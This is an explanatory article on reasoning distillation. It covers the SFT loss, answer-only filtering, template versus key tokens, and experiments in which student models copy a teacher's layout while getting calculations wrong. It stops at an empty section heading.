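# Why student models trained on a teacher's reasoning traces copy the layout and lose the mathematics

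## How a student model is trained on a teacher's worked solutions

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model, the student, on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. The text that a model writes between a question and its final answer is a reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. Developers use distillation because large models are expensive to run and because it often raises a small model's test scores a great deal.

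A recurring fault of training on a teacher's worked solutions is that the student may write traces that look like the teacher's, with the same headings, step numbers and phrases such as "let me check", but with wrong calculations and inferences between them.

### From a question to a weight update

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an input with the text the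 model should produce.

*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers on the method, shows such a pair. In the input, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The target text states that Roger started with 5 balls and that the two cans hold 6, then ends with "5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11."

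The training program gives the student the question and reads off the probability that the student assigns to the first token of the target. Whatever token the student favored, the program then supplies the real one and moves to the next position, and so on to the end. Researchers call this teacher forcing. At each position the program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the target's token. The sum of these terms is the loss:

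$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the target, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the target's tokens before it. Suppose the student gives "Roger" a probability of 0.9 at the start, and gives "11" a probability of 0.2 after "5 + 6 =". "Roger" then adds about 0.1 to the loss, and "11" adds about 1.6. The program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. If the student is shown the same text again, it will give "11" a somewhat higher probability. The procedure never carries out the addition, because "11" is just a token to predict, like "Roger".

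Developers can choose which tokens count towards the loss. Many exclude the question, so the student reads it but trains only on the response. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) tested six combinations of question, trace and answer. Their loss also trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position. Students whose loss excluded the trace did worst on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. When the loss included the trace, adding the question or the answer made little difference. Traces made up 72 to 85 percent of all tokens in the five datasets they used, so the student's training consists mostly of fitting the teacher's intermediate text.

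### The pipeline and its origins

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) set out the method in three steps in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. First, they asked a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights to solve questions, using the prompt "Let's think step by step". Second, they discarded the traces whose final answers didn't match the known ones. Third, they fine-tuned much smaller models on the remaining traces by ordinary next-token prediction. Magister and colleagues developed the method at about the same time.

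The gains were large for the time. A student with 6.7 billion weights answered 33 percent of the questions correctly on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The same model scored 5 percent when it was only prompted to reason step by step. Training on up to 64 different teacher traces per question raised its score to 53 percent. Magister and colleagues raised the accuracy of an 11-billion-weight student on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 8 to 22 percent. Accuracy reached 38 percent when an external calculator redid the sums in the student's traces, so in many of its failures the student had set up the problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

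Later pipelines differ mainly in how they obtain the target text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) has no access to the teacher's own trace, so it collects an answer and some brief steps, then expands them through follow-up questions. Before training, it removes duplicate headings and repeated statements of the answer. The student receives only the original problem and the cleaned-up solution, not the exchange that produced it. In most other pipelines, too, the student cannot see how the teacher arrived at the text.

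### From short solutions to long traces

The teacher solutions used in 2022 were short and went straight from the question to the answer, usually in one block of text. Ho and colleagues at first capped theirs at 128 tokens.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had learned to write much longer traces through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for correct answers. Long traces contain backtracking, where the model drops one approach and starts another. In one example from the paper, an early version of the model does several lines of algebra on an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", and starts again from the original equation. Long traces also contain verification steps, which are passages worded as checks of an earlier result. Special markers usually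 separate the trace from a tidy solution that follows it.

DeepSeek released six students, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion weights, alongside the main model. It trained them by SFT alone on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning traces. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens. Each student went through the data two or three times.

The results made reasoning distillation common practice. The smallest student scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model from OpenAI. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6 percent, while the same starting model scored 47.0 percent when Guo and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. Other groups then built open datasets of long traces. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight student on the largest dataset in *OpenThoughts*,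 which has 1.2 million examples, and the student scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME. Gains this large are hard to explain if students learn only a manner of writing.

### What the answer filter leaves unchecked

Most of these pipelines keep a trace only if its final answer matches the known answer, which a program can check with very little compute. The check doesn't examine the steps, so a trace with a wrong step can still pass if two errors cancel or a multiple-choice guess is lucky.

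Ho and colleagues read a teacher's right-answer traces from a multiple-choice test about dates and found faulty reasoning in 28 percent. Removing those traces raised students' scores by 5 to 8 percentage points when the number of training examples was held equal. But removing them also shrank the training set, and students trained on the larger, unfiltered set scored 5 to 11 points higher than those trained only on the traces that remained. Guha and colleagues tested many ways of filtering answers. None gave a significant improvement, and they left filtering out of the process for making their final dataset. Both results are based on final-answer scores, so they don't show whether the students' own steps got better or worse.

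Some wrong traces do more damage than others. When a teacher cannot solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the correct answer and ask for a trace that leads there. The resulting trace can contain almost no reasoning. *HEAL* (2026) gives the example "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36", which passes any filter that checks only the final answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the harm this remedy does. They had one model, Qwen3-8B, write traces for the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. The first gave only the problem. The second added the answer and asked for a trace leading to it. After discarding every trace with a wrong answer, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems,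 the first copy scored 95.1 percent and the second 78.9 percent. Cutting the first set's traces to the length of the second's did not change the result. Most of the harm came from asking the model to write towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but asked for a derivation first, the student scored 90.7 percent.

That seems to contradict Magister and colleagues, who deliberately gave their teacher the answer. The hint raised the teacher's share of correct solutions on GSM8K from 60 to 79 percent, and some of the traces suggested that most of the gain came from corrected steps. But they only compared the teacher's output with and without the hint, and did not train a student on each. Their student's score also had less room to fall, since it started at 8 percent, whereas Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training.

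Some pipelines also check the steps. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) uses a second language model to reject traces with made-up or irrelevant steps after the answer filter. DeepSeek used a model as judge for part of its data, and the sample instructions refer to the reasoning as well as the conclusion. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. These last criteria select for readability, so they make the training text look more uniform without making its mathematics sounder.

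Filtering solutions by their final answers may miss a decline in reasoning, at least in medicine, because a student's accuracy can rise while its steps get worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained a student on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions and had another model judge each step. The student's accuracy, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7 to 84.1 percent, but the share of its steps containing a factual error also rose, from 30.6 to 50.3 percent. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, that share rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent. A filter that checks only final answers would keep all of those traces for training the next student. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but two clinicians who labeled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them each found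 a gap of about 13 points.

The same pattern is weaker in mathematics. On GSM8K, the judge flagged 6.7 percent of the student's steps before training and 11.3 percent after. The teacher's rate was 8.8 percent, higher than the untrained student's, so some of the increase may come directly from the training text. Jiang and colleagues treat mathematics as outside their main finding because a medical answer constrains the explanation much less than a mathematical answer does.

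### Surface template and step dependencies

The surface template of a trace is whatever recurs from problem to problem, such as headings, numbering, stock phrases, the order of the sections and the typical length. Its step dependencies are how each step uses and follows from earlier results. In the tennis-ball solution, "The answer is" belongs to the template. The 11 depends on the 6, and the 6 depends on there being two cans of three balls each.

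The templates in a teacher's solutions come partly from its developers' choices. To get solutions to very easy problems, DeepSeek prompted a model with a sample that answers "How much is 5+4?" using a "Solution" heading, a "Step 1", a "Step 2" and a boxed final answer. Human annotators also rewrote some early traces in a conversational first person, and a model then rewrote more in the same style. Guo and colleagues warn that this vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's choices and may lead people to trust the model more than they should. A student trained on such traces also learns their tone.

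*Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints a pair of traces that show a student reproducing a template while breaking a dependency. The question lists objects on a floor, including two magenta "scrunchiephone chargers" and three silver ones, and asks how many chargers remain after all the magenta items are removed. The teacher is OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and the student is Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B.

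| Part of the trace | Teacher | Student | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "According to this question, there are" | the same words | template |
| Facts | two magenta chargers, three silver | the same facts | content, correct in both |
| Link | "If we remove all the magenta items" | the same words, plus "from the floor" | mostly template |
| Result | "only the silver" chargers, then "three" | "2 silver" chargers | content that decides the answer |
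| Close | "Therefore, the answer is (D)" | "Therefore, the answer is (C)" | template, with a letter that follows from the result |

The student's error is the token "2" in its second sentence. The first sentence states that there are three silver chargers, and removing magenta objects doesn't change that number, so the second sentence should also say three. There are two magenta chargers, but we can't tell from the trace alone whether the student took the number from there. The last sentence chooses (C), which is the correct option for a count of two.

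A step like this one, whose content decides the final answer, is a key step. Dai and colleagues estimate that key steps make up only about 4.7 percent of a trace. Their example is a hand-picked failure by a small model from 2023, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how often students fail this way.

The literature has no settled terms for that distinction, and "structure" is especially ambiguous. Ho and colleagues write that a student learns mainly from the "structure" of the teacher's output, by which they mean the presence of intermediate reasoning. Guo and colleagues use "structural format" to mean a layout that puts the trace between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The student in the charger example copied its teacher's structure almost perfectly in the layout sense, but lost it in the logical sense, the one meant by "mathematical structure", at the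 step where it had to count the silver chargers.

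## What the training loss rewards

SFT scores every token of a trace by the same rule. The way the loss is calculated supports only part of many researchers' explanation that this uniform scoring makes a student copy a teacher's manner and miss its reasoning.

### How a low average can hide wrong mathematics

Developers usually watch the SFT loss as an average over the *T* tokens of the target text. Let *p* be the student's probability for a target token. For a trace made up of template tokens and key tokens, the ones that decide the final answer, the average is

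$$\bar{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t \in \text{template}} \log p_t + \sum_{t \in \text{key}} \log p_t\right)$$

A student can have a low average loss and still rarely get every key token right. In a hypothetical trace of 200 tokens, the student gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 190 template tokens and 0.6 to each of ten key tokens. Each template token adds about 0.01 to the loss and each key token about 0.51. The total is 1.91 + 5.11 = 7.02, so the average is about 0.035 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which corresponds to a typical probability of about 97 percent per token. If the student samples tokens from these probabilities and the draws are independent, it gets all ten key tokens right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent of the time.

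Independence is a simplification. Later numbers in a real trace depend on earlier ones, so errors tend to cluster, and a student with the same average loss could finish more traces without any error. The way the student picks tokens also matters. If it always picked the most probable token, it would get all ten right, because a token with a probability of 0.6 is always the most probable. However, eight key tokens at 0.9 and two at about 0.12 give the same total loss, and a student picking tokens this way would then probably get those two wrong every time.

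The average also measures progress poorly. Suppose the same student assigned a probability of 0.5 to each template token and 0.3 to each key token at the start of training.

| Stage of training | Loss from 190 template tokens | Loss from 10 key tokens | Key tokens' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5 and 0.3) | 131.7 | 12.0 | 8 percent |
| Later (0.99 and 0.6) | 1.9 | 5.1 | 73 percent |

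About 95 percent of the fall in the loss comes from the template, so the falling curve mostly reflects the student learning the layout.

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found a case in which lower loss went with weaker students. They collected correct traces for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two teachers, a DeepSeek-R1 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trained four base models on each set of traces. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Yet all four models scored higher on average over five mathematics tests after training on the gpt-oss traces. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.6 percent with the gpt-oss traces and 49.5 percent with the DeepSeek traces, and Llama3.1-8B averaged 50.5 and 29.5 percent. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on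 output length closed the gap.

The two losses come from different texts, so the lower one doesn't mean a student learned its material better. DeepSeek's traces contain more tokens that are easy to predict, and after training, about 75 percent of their tokens had a loss below 0.1. On the tokens that stayed hard, the average losses were much closer, at about 1.5 for the DeepSeek traces and 1.8 for the others. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to DeepSeek's tendency to start new approaches without following them through.

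### Do key tokens count for too little?

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li et al., 2025) makes the common complaint that SFT penalizes all tokens uniformly, although only a few determine whether the reasoning is correct. The loss formula does give every token the same coefficient, but tokens can still have very different effects on the model's weights.

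A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. In the invented trace, the push towards the target is therefore 0.01 at a template token and 0.4 at a key token. The pushes add up to 1.9 for the template and 4.0 for the key tokens. The ten key tokens are only 5 percent of the text, but they supply about 73 percent of the loss and 68 percent of the total push. The complaint fits much better at the start of training, before the student has learned the template, when the key tokens supply only 7 percent of the push.

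This automatic emphasis can be misplaced. The student may give a target a low *p* because it is a hard inference, but also because it is a mistake by the teacher or an arbitrary choice of words. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) observes that SFT makes its strongest corrections at the tokens whose reliability is most in doubt. In the traces that Li and colleagues studied, the most common tokens among the tenth with the highest loss were words that open a new step, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now", rather than details of calculations. Li and colleagues call these words key reasoning tokens because the words direct what follows. But several openings would often serve equally well, and the student can only guess which one the teacher used.

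Researchers have not settled whether the tokens that decide an answer are also the uncertain ones. To find decisive tokens, Ruan and colleagues took a model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, replaced one token at a time with the model's second and third choices, and let the model finish the solution. If both replacements led to a wrong answer, they labeled the original token critical. Between 6.7 and 11.6 percent of tokens met that test, depending on the model. Most were numbers (over 80 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and over 50 percent for Llama3.1-8B). The models did not assign lower probabilities to critical tokens than to other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B gave critical tokens an average probability of 0.905 and the rest 0.904.

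On those figures, key tokens would contribute no more than their proportional share of the loss, and the 73 percent in the invented trace would be far too high. But the figures come from the model's own solutions, in which every token was already its first choice. A teacher's trace contains tokens the student would not have picked, so the gap could be wider there.

The digits of a calculation may be easy or hard to predict, depending on whether the student has already mastered that calculation. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reports that a model writing out arithmetic was markedly less certain at the steps that processed digits beyond the length it had trained on, and that an error there always produced a wrong answer. *TTPO* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which the uncertainty was about which geometric fact to use. Once the student and the teacher had chosen a setup, both were nearly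 certain of every coordinate.

### What repeats and what changes

Repetition explains the copied layout better than the template's weight in the loss does. Suppose 10,000 traces share the 190-token template. In one pass through the data, the student is trained on each template token 10,000 times in the same place, and every update pushes its prediction in the same direction. The key tokens change with the problem. An update that makes "11" more likely after "5 + 6 =" helps with a new problem only if it also improves the prediction for, say, "7 + 8 =". The student can lower its training loss just as far by memorizing the one result, so the training loss doesn't distinguish memorizing from learning to add.

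Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this difference to classify tokens in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*. They shuffled 1 percent of a dataset so that each request was paired with the response to another. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the mismatched pairs, then compared its loss on each token of the unshuffled data with the original model's. They classified a token as boilerplate if its loss had fallen, because the model could predict it without seeing the right request, and as reasoning otherwise. The test classified "I should call" as boilerplate and the part of a tool's name that referred to smartphones as reasoning.

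During the real training, Ye and colleagues gave more weight to whichever group had the larger total loss at the time, usually the reasoning group. This raised LLaMA3-8B's average over four tests from 52.5 percent with plain SFT to 59.3 percent, and LLaMA3.1-8B's from 55.4 to 60.0 percent. The gain also depended on how they sorted the text. When they identified boilerplate with handwritten text patterns instead, LLaMA3-8B averaged 49.6 percent, below plain SFT.

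Their tasks involved choosing and calling software tools, and the method may transfer badly to mathematics. When a response repeated a tool's name, the test labeled the second occurrence boilerplate, because the earlier text was enough to predict it. The test could also label the 11 in "5 + 6 = 11" boilerplate, since a model can work it out from "5 + 6" without knowing the question.

*Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical version of this idea, called the template-content structure. The paper tries to explain how a model that only learns to predict the next token could learn to reason. A vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ sequences of five tokens, far more than GPT-3's roughly 10¹¹ weights, so a model could not learn a separate prediction for each sequence. *Parrot Mind* therefore divides a solution into template tokens, which depend only on earlier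 template tokens, and content tokens, which may depend on everything before them. The model then needs only one template for each type of problem. The number of predictions it must learn grows in proportion to the number of problem types and the length of the solutions, instead of exponentially with length.

The paper's main result on generalization is that if a model with this structure can reproduce one training solution exactly, it will write the same template for any other problem of that type. The proof goes through the solution one token at a time, but it has nothing to prove at content tokens because the theorem covers only the template. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the numbers inside the template are right.

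Yang and colleagues offer an informal account of how the model produces the content. The template leaves blanks, and the model fills each one by "pointing" to the right name or number in the question. This explains a blank such as "x = the number of chickens", but not a result that doesn't appear in the question. They treat a calculation such as 60/2 = 30 as a smaller template inside the larger one, and the model has to learn this smaller template from other examples.

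The argument makes three strong assumptions: that language divides into two such kinds of token, that the model can recall a training solution perfectly, and that the solutions line up token by token. Yang and colleagues also prove only that some transformer can behave this way, not that training will produce one. Their "template" includes the method of solution as well as the layout, so a student that had learned it would have learned some mathematics. In a question about someone's age, for example, the words "in ... years" must belong to the template because they show that the solver should add.

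Their experiment used a task in which a model joins the last letters of several words. They swapped the words and letters in fixed solutions and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each position, expecting little change at template positions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure separated template from content with a score of 0.99 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 1.00 for the 70-billion-weight version. Yet the models solved only 9.6 and 28.4 percent of the problems, so a model's predictions can distinguish template from content almost perfectly even when most of its answers are wrong. A second measure, of how far apart the two kinds of position were, rose from 0.72 to 0.82 as accuracy increased.

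The account suggests that varying the content while keeping the template fixed would help. Yang and colleagues tried this on word problems about counting chickens and rabbits, and it improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 more than replacing random words with synonyms did.

### Training on the steps that decide the answer

In *Beyond Imitation* (2024), the first version of the paper with the charger example, Dai and colleagues proposed finding the key steps and training on them directly. Their method, EDIT, starts with pairs of traces that follow similar steps to different answers. To make the pairs, they first had the teacher, GPT-3.5, answer every question. Where it was wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for a new trace. Where it was right, they asked for a similar trace that reached a wrong answer. Giving it only a wrong answer to aim for rarely worked, because it kept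 solving the problem correctly, so they had to show it examples of right and wrong pairs first.

An algorithm then computes the minimum edit distance between the two traces, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The method treats the words that have to change as the key steps. The 4.7 percent figure is the average edit distance as a share of the text. The method is crude because the algorithm also marks harmless rewording. In the charger pair, the right trace mentions "a total of 5" chargers and the wrong one doesn't, so the algorithm marks those words as well as the wrong number.

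Training has two stages. The student first goes through ordinary SFT on the correct traces, including the ones the teacher corrected. It then trains on the pairs with a loss that covers only the differences:

$$L_{\text{key}} = -\alpha \sum_{t \in K^+} \log p(y^+_t) \; + \; \beta \sum_{t \in K^-} \log p(y^-_t)$$

*K*⁺ contains the tokens that appear only in the right trace, and *K*⁻ contains those that appear only in the wrong one. Each token's probability depends on the question and on the tokens before it in the same trace. Lowering this loss makes the tokens in *K*⁺ more probable and those in *K*⁻ less probable, while the tokens that the traces share have no weight. Dai and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.025.

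Their student was LLaMA2-7B. They tested it on five sets of questions and compared several versions of the training.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT on the teacher's correct traces | 41.8 |
| Plain SFT, with examples repeated to match EDIT's amount of data | 42.8 |
| Plain SFT on all right and wrong traces, with the wrong ones marked | 43.8 |
| Plain SFT on the correct traces plus the corrected ones | 44.3 |
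| EDIT, with no corrected traces in the first stage | 44.3 |
| Full EDIT | 46.5 |

EDIT beat plain SFT by 4.7 points. Adding the corrected traces to the ordinary training data accounted for 2.5 of those points, and the key-step loss added the other 2.2.

Even that 2.2-point gain is weak evidence that key tokens merely need more weight. When Dai and colleagues set β to zero, so that the student trained only on the key steps of the right traces, the average rose from 44.32 to 44.96. Training only on the wrong traces' key steps gave no gain. The full gain required both and was sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.05 brought the average back down to 44.36. The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. The 1,402 pairs that began with a real teacher mistake averaged 46.4, almost as high as all 5,207 pairs together.

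The evidence on mathematics is thin. Only 200 of the 5,207 training examples were mathematical, and those were simple. EDIT raised the score on GSM8K from 15.4 to 17.5 percent and on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 5.1 to 5.6 percent. The score on multi-step arithmetic rose from 8 to 18 percent, but plain SFT on the same right and wrong traces also reached 18. Most of the other tests were language puzzles, school science questions and exams. Both models date from 2023, and their solutions were far shorter than the traces that current students learn from.

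### Other ways to weight the loss

Later researchers have tried many other weightings, and they disagree about whether tokens with a high loss should count more or less. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that train only on the tokens with the highest loss, and one that gives those tokens the least weight. The former assume that a high loss marks a hard step the student needs to practice more, while the latter assumes that it marks noise the student should ignore. The survey notes that neither probability nor loss alone separates hard steps from noise well.

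Some weightings correct for length instead. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) averages the loss separately over the reasoning and the final answer, then weights the two averages equally. In the OpenThoughts data, this would raise the answer section's weight in the loss from about 20 percent, its share of the response's length, to 50 percent. An earlier study by the same group found that such balancing improved results. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) changes the balance on a schedule during training and reports gains of up to 3 percent for models that work with images and text.

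These gains are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that adding the answer to the loss made little difference once the trace was in it. They had another model check 100 examples from each of two datasets. In 89 percent of one sample and 93 percent of the other, the trace already contained everything of substance in the answer section, so putting more weight on the answer would mostly repeat what the student learns from the trace. Position mattered more in their experiments, where students trained on only the first half of each text kept about 91 percent of the full performance on average and those trained on only the second half did much worse. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) goes further and limits the teacher's guidance to the uncertain tokens near the start of a response, where the student settles on an approach.

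Ruan and colleagues report the clearest gains in mathematics. They trained models only on the critical tokens, those that affect the answer, in the models' own correct solutions. Averaged over eleven mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.2 percent, against 52.8 with plain SFT. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B (63.5 against 61.1) and Llama3.1-8B (39.2 against 38.7). Choosing the same number of tokens by the model's uncertainty worked less well, and for Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B it did worse than plain SFT.

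Ruan and colleagues' explanation concerns the other 90 percent of the text. Plain SFT pushes the probability of every target token towards 1, even where a different word would do. The new method does not train on the replaceable tokens, so the model keeps its own range of wordings and approaches. On GSM8K, its models were also more likely to find at least one correct solution in up to 20 attempts. When the researchers trained only on numerical tokens, Qwen2.5-7B still did better than with plain SFT, but Llama3.1-8B did much worse.

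Most of these experiments involve no teacher, so they don't test whether a student copies someone else's template. Ruan and colleagues came closer when they trained OLMo2-7B on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different family. After plain SFT on those solutions, OLMo2-7B scored 4.7 points lower than after plain SFT on its own. When they trained it on only the 15 percent of Qwen's tokens that a scoring method rated most important, its score rose by 4.8 points, to about the level it had reached with its own solutions.

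## How far layout alone raises test scores

To find out how much of the benefit comes from layout, several groups have kept the layout of the traces, corrupted the content and trained a student on the result. If that student scores almost as high as one trained on intact traces, the researchers conclude that students mainly learn the layout. That conclusion depends on how well the student performed before training and how much of the content the researchers destroyed. The best-known experiments are weak on at least one of these points.

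### Ten solutions with damaged content

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten solutions at a time. (This is not the group behind *Parrot Mind*.) The student was a base model, which has had general training but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The teacher was the instruction-trained version of the same model. For each of five mathematics tests, the researchers took ten problems of a similar kind, collected the teacher's solutions and trained the student on them for 20 passes. They then repeated the training with solutions they had damaged in various ways.

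| Ten training examples | Average over five tests | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 | – |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100 percent |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 62.6 | 94 percent |
| Solutions with disrupted steps | 52.4 | 56 percent |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 | 53 percent |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 | 34 percent |
| Final answers only | 8.3 | none (below the base model) |

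A model can hardly learn much mathematics from ten examples, so Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to "format alignment". They use "format" to mean the whole step-by-step procedure, including the order of the steps and the logical flow between them. This is much broader than a surface template because it includes some of the dependencies between steps. Disrupting the steps lowered scores by almost 12 points.

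The mismatched solutions seem to come closest to isolating layout, and they kept only a third of the gain. That figure is hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes these examples as reasoning that does not match the final answer, so it is unclear how they differ from solutions with wrong answers. The scores on individual tests also form a pattern that a general benefit from layout would not produce. With mismatched solutions, the score on MATH-500 fell from 54.2 to 48.4 percent, while the score on CollegeMath, a set of undergraduate problems, rose from 21.6 to 45.1. With disrupted steps, MATH-500 rose to 69.8 and CollegeMath barely changed, at 21.8.

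Some of the variation is probably noise. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, the student scored 84.2 percent on GSM8K after training on correct solutions and 88.2 percent after training on solutions with wrong answers. When they repeated the training on correct solutions with five random sets of ten, the student averaged 89.9 percent, so the apparent advantage of wrong answers on that test disappears. They report no such repeats for the damaged sets.

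The collapse from training on final answers alone is simpler to explain than the others. A student trained this way learns to answer at once, so it no longer writes out the intermediate results it needs for a hard problem. The collapse is evidence that writing a trace helps at test time, but it doesn't show what the student learned from the content of the traces.

More data soon stopped helping. The researchers mixed solutions for four of the tests and varied the number from each subset. The average was 62.4 percent with two examples per subset, 65.3 with ten and 64.2 with 2,500. They conclude that imitation of format saturates quickly. However, the teacher averaged only 66.8 on those tests, 1.5 points more than the student with ten examples per subset. A student seldom gains much from more of a teacher's solutions once it performs almost as well as the teacher. The plateau therefore doesn't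 show that gains from a stronger teacher's data would level off too.

Good layout alone was also not enough to raise scores. Ten correct, well-formatted solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lowered the student's average over six tests from 34.5 to 30.4 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to a poor fit between teacher and student.

### What the base model could already do

A base model continues a text in any plausible way, so it may not answer a question it is given. *Position* (2025) describes a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with the wrong option and then explained why that option was wrong. A scoring program that reads only the first letter would count this as a reasoning failure. Low scores before training can therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

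The effect can be very large. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with four kinds of prompt. The model scored 0 percent with DeepSeek-R1's prompt format, 50.6 percent with Qwen's own chat format, 61.6 percent with four worked examples before the question, and 69.0 percent with the question alone. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports nearly the same score for the question alone, 68.5 percent averaged over 16 attempts.

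Yang and colleagues' student was the same model, and its base scores are close to those that Liu and colleagues got with Qwen's chat format, so Yang and colleagues probably used that format or a similar one. The table compares their results with the best base scores reported elsewhere. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems. The GSM8K figure of 91.6 comes from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), whose evaluation included worked examples in the prompt.

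| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, as Yang and colleagues measured it | 54.2 | 16.1 | 59.4 |
| Base model, with a better prompt | 69.0 | 34.7 | 91.6 |
| After ten correct solutions | 81.2 | 38.8 | 84.2 |
| After ten with wrong answers | 79.2 | 37.8 | 88.2 |
| After ten with disrupted steps | 69.8 | 29.5 | 83.6 |
| After ten with garbled characters | 64.4 | 25.9 | 80.1 |
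| After ten mismatched solutions | 48.4 | 24.3 | 67.6 |

When the base model is well prompted, the gain from training on correct solutions shrinks from 27 points to 12 on MATH-500 and from 23 to 4 on OlympiadBench, and on GSM8K it becomes a loss. The garbled and mismatched solutions left the student below the well-prompted base model on all three tests, and the disrupted ones beat it only on MATH-500, by less than a point. Only the two sets with legible steps in their original order still gave a clear gain on MATH-500. The scores come from different groups with different settings, so the small gaps mean little, but the large ones would probably remain if the settings matched.

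A change of prompt could therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of layout without any training. Under this rival explanation, fine-tuning brings out ability that the base model already had. Liu and colleagues found that all the base models they examined could solve mathematics problems before further training. They suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the general training data, which would explain why Qwen2.5 models answer best when given only the question.

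Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, and fine-tuning scored much higher. But when they put two worked examples in the prompt, the base model's score on GSM8K fell from 57.7 to 28.1 percent, far below the official 91.6. The prompt or the answer-extraction program was probably at fault. The base model also scored 21.6 percent on CollegeMath in the main comparison but 37.5 in the prompting comparison. If the higher figure is right, the gain on that test was 10 points instead of 26.

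*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying a model's chat format lowered mathematics accuracy in all six models tested. In reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers and found that understated base scores made the real improvement unclear in most of them. The choice of baseline can also change which models seem to benefit most. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), choosing models by their gains under the wrong baseline prompt lost 13 points per chosen model on MATH-500.

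The "ability already present" may be partly memory. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 40 percent of each MATH-500 question, the model still answered correctly 31 percent of the time, which suggests it had seen the test in training. On the 2024 AIME, it solved four of 30 problems whether it received the whole question or 40 percent of it. Gains on these tests could therefore include better recall of known answers as well as better reasoning.

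### Why weaker base models gained almost nothing

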